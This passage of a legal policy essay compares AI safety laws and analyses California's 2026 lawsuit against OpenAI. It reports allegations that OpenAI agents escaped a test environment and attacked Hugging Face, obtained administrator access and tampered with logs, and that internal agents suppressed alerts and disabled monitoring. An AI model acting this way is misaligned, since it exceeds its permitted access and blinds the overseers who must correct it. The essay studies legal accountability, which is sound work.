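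This makes precise promises risky. Suppose one developer promises an internal audit of every safeguard each year and misses one, while another promises to review its safeguards "as appropriate" and reviews none. The first has broken its framework and therefore the law, while the second may have a defence even though it did less. Developers' lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the second wording. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate frameworks for legal purposes. A court may have to interpret even a firm promise, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

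With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it could lawfully report that none did. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries sent to the Office are exempt from public records requests. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

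Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not ordinarily qualify. A model's deception of its developer can qualify, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

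OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs during a test that was meant to measure their hacking ability, not to elicit deception. A regulator could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, but OpenAI could reply that the attack did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August. Outsiders could not have requested a copy. From January 2027, the office will publish yearly figures on incidents, but only anonymized and aggregated ones.

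A large developer that breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or misleads the public about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty is roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated a single audit at the second of their four levels would cost. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) graded the law against ten governance principles, found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits.

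### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could reveal broken commitments that a developer's own summary would leave out, if auditors can see logs and internal records instead of relying on what managers tell them.

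The European Union comes closest to requiring an internal audit function. Its AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Under commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about serious risks. They must also give the responsible staff enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture.

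These roles resemble the Three Lines Model. The people responsible for assurance tell the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The code suggests an internal audit function for this and asks for outside assurance only "as appropriate". A developer could therefore sign the code, set up a well-run internal audit team and never have an outsider review its risk management as a whole. Other parts of the code cover outside evaluation of particular models.

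| Measure | Internal structure | Outside test | Who sees the result | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An internal team and an independent board committee | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | The board committee; publication is optional | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever governance the company's framework describes | Only if the framework promises one | The public sees frameworks and summaries; a state office receives confidential reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
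| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework similar to California's | No yearly audit | The public and a state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Named responsibilities, including internal assurance | Outside evaluation of models in many cases; wider assurance "as appropriate" | The EU's AI Office, with some summaries for the public | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

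European fines could be far larger. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe $600 million, equal to the maximum penalty for 600 violations of SB 53. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

### When a unit or an audit could help a company in court

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A compliance unit could help a developer most in claiming this exception. Suppose a developer announces that it followed its framework for every release, and a monitor turns out to have been off for a month. To claim the exception, the developer could show that its compliance staff had checked and found nothing wrong.

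To decide whether the statement was reasonable, a judge should ask what the staff had checked. The company would have a strong case, even though the statement was wrong, if the staff had tested the monitor and compared its logs with computing records, but a weak one if they had read only the monitoring policy. A judge who accepted the clean report without asking would be treating it as many judges treated equal opportunity policies. Even a successful defence would excuse only the statement, and the company could still owe a penalty for leaving the monitor off.

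SB 53 also contains two narrow clauses under which a developer is "deemed in compliance". The first lets a developer put its required disclosures in a longer document, such as a model's system card. The second lets it follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of California's, if the state finds the federal standard at least substantially equivalent. The Accord could not serve as that standard because it contains no rules on reporting incidents. A developer that chose a federal standard and then failed to meet it would still violate SB 53.

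In Europe, developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is not conclusive evidence, but the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a developer that breaks the law might pay less for having signed. Official European technical standards will offer stronger protection once they exist, because a developer that follows them will be presumed to comply with the duties they cover unless the Commission shows otherwise.

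An earlier version of SB 813 would have given certified models some protection in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. BillTrack50 describes this kind of protection as a "rebuttable presumption of reasonable care". Suppose a certified model disables a hospital's computers and the hospital sues. The judge would start by assuming that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the hospital would have to produce evidence to the contrary, most of which would be in the developer's files.

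A presumption that certified developers took care is more generous than the defence the Supreme Court gave employers in 1998, because the injured person has to prove a lack of care, whereas employers have to prove their defence. Such a rule could still be worthwhile if certification required repeated technical tests, because developers would have a reason to submit to them. But if an auditor could certify a model just by reading the company's policies, developers would gain legal protection without having to make anything safer.

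A certificate could also influence a judge without any formal presumption, as employers' policies did in intentional discrimination cases. A certificate from a state-approved auditor would probably look more impressive than a company's own policy.

### How far the comparison with employment law goes

Like employment law, AI safety has vague rules and outcomes that are hard to observe, and a profession has begun to sell the structures companies may need. Auditors who call for rules on auditing resemble the consultants who advised employers on civil rights law, although Desai wants rules that make audits harder to pass.

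AI companies could also shape the legal standard more directly than employers did. Under the Accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. SB 53 requires every large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the six companies agreed that quarterly checks of a monitor were enough, a seventh could adopt the same practice, and a regulator might find it hard to call it careless. Legal endogeneity, which took decades of court decisions in employment law, would then happen without them.

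The Accord acknowledges that lawmakers might later turn its steps into law. Incoming committee chairs in Congress have promised to oversee AI companies. States may move faster, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. If lawmakers copy the Accord's wording, "operating as intended" will become a legal test, and companies will still decide what they intended.

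The comparison is weaker on enforcement because an employee who sued for discrimination often had little money and no access to the employer's records. California's attorney general has a legal staff and can demand documents before deciding whether to sue, as he did with OpenAI in October. Private plaintiffs would be more like the employee, especially if a certificate counted against them.

Experts can also retest a technical safeguard directly. Judges' deference to employers grew over decades, while SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The resemblance is a reason to watch how judges treat compliance units, but it doesn't prove that judges will defer to those units.

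### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

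Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, although California can use the first to enforce other laws that a business has broken. If Bonta had accused OpenAI only of breaking its own framework, OpenAI could have answered that it followed the framework. That answer would not fully rebut a claim that the company's testing was unreasonably dangerous, because a developer can comply with a framework that is too weak.

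The state's allegations go well beyond the attack on Hugging Face:

- About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days after escaping a testing environment.
- OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.
- Agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
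- Agents that OpenAI used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the last of these allegations, and also that OpenAI had disclosed the problem itself in October. The figure of 80 incidents also comes from OpenAI, and it does not mean that the company's agents carried out 80 cyberattacks. Bonta argues that, given this record, OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

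No court has ruled on any of this. Bonta's office claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To decide whether it was, a judge would have to look at what OpenAI knew before it began the test. Useful evidence would include records of earlier escapes, the review of the testing environment, and any warnings from staff. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack.

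A good internal process could therefore hurt a company in court. If an auditor had warned in May that the testing environment was insecure, and managers had gone ahead, the warning would help prove that they could have foreseen the attack. A company that never checked its security would have no such warning on record. Courts could reduce this incentive not to check by treating a failure to check as evidence of carelessness too, and by giving companies credit when they act on their auditors' findings.

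Pusateri's point about other labs could help OpenAI show that the problem was hard to avoid. It could also help the state, because a danger that every major lab has identified is difficult to call unforeseeable. Much would depend on when OpenAI learned of the danger, since some of the other labs' incidents became public only after the Hugging Face attack.

The judge would have to decide the deception claim by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did. If OpenAI said it monitored its models, a single attack would not make that statement false, but the statement might be misleading if the monitoring left out whole categories of use. The nuisance claim requires a broader judgement, because California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A compliance file could show how OpenAI ran its tests, but not whether the public should have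 had to bear the risk.

OpenAI might also cite its board's safety committee as evidence of care. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under an agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A judge who wants to avoid the mistakes of the employment cases would then ask what the committee knew about the July test and whether the test could start without its approval.

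The state seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the computing that METR used to investigate one of those incidents. The total could be much larger if the court counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement reached, as California courts have sometimes done. For a million people, it would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

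The court could also order OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices. Bonta wants the court to require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If he wins, the judge will have to decide whether to accept OpenAI's own compliance reports or appoint an outsider to test the monitors and look for unmonitored models.
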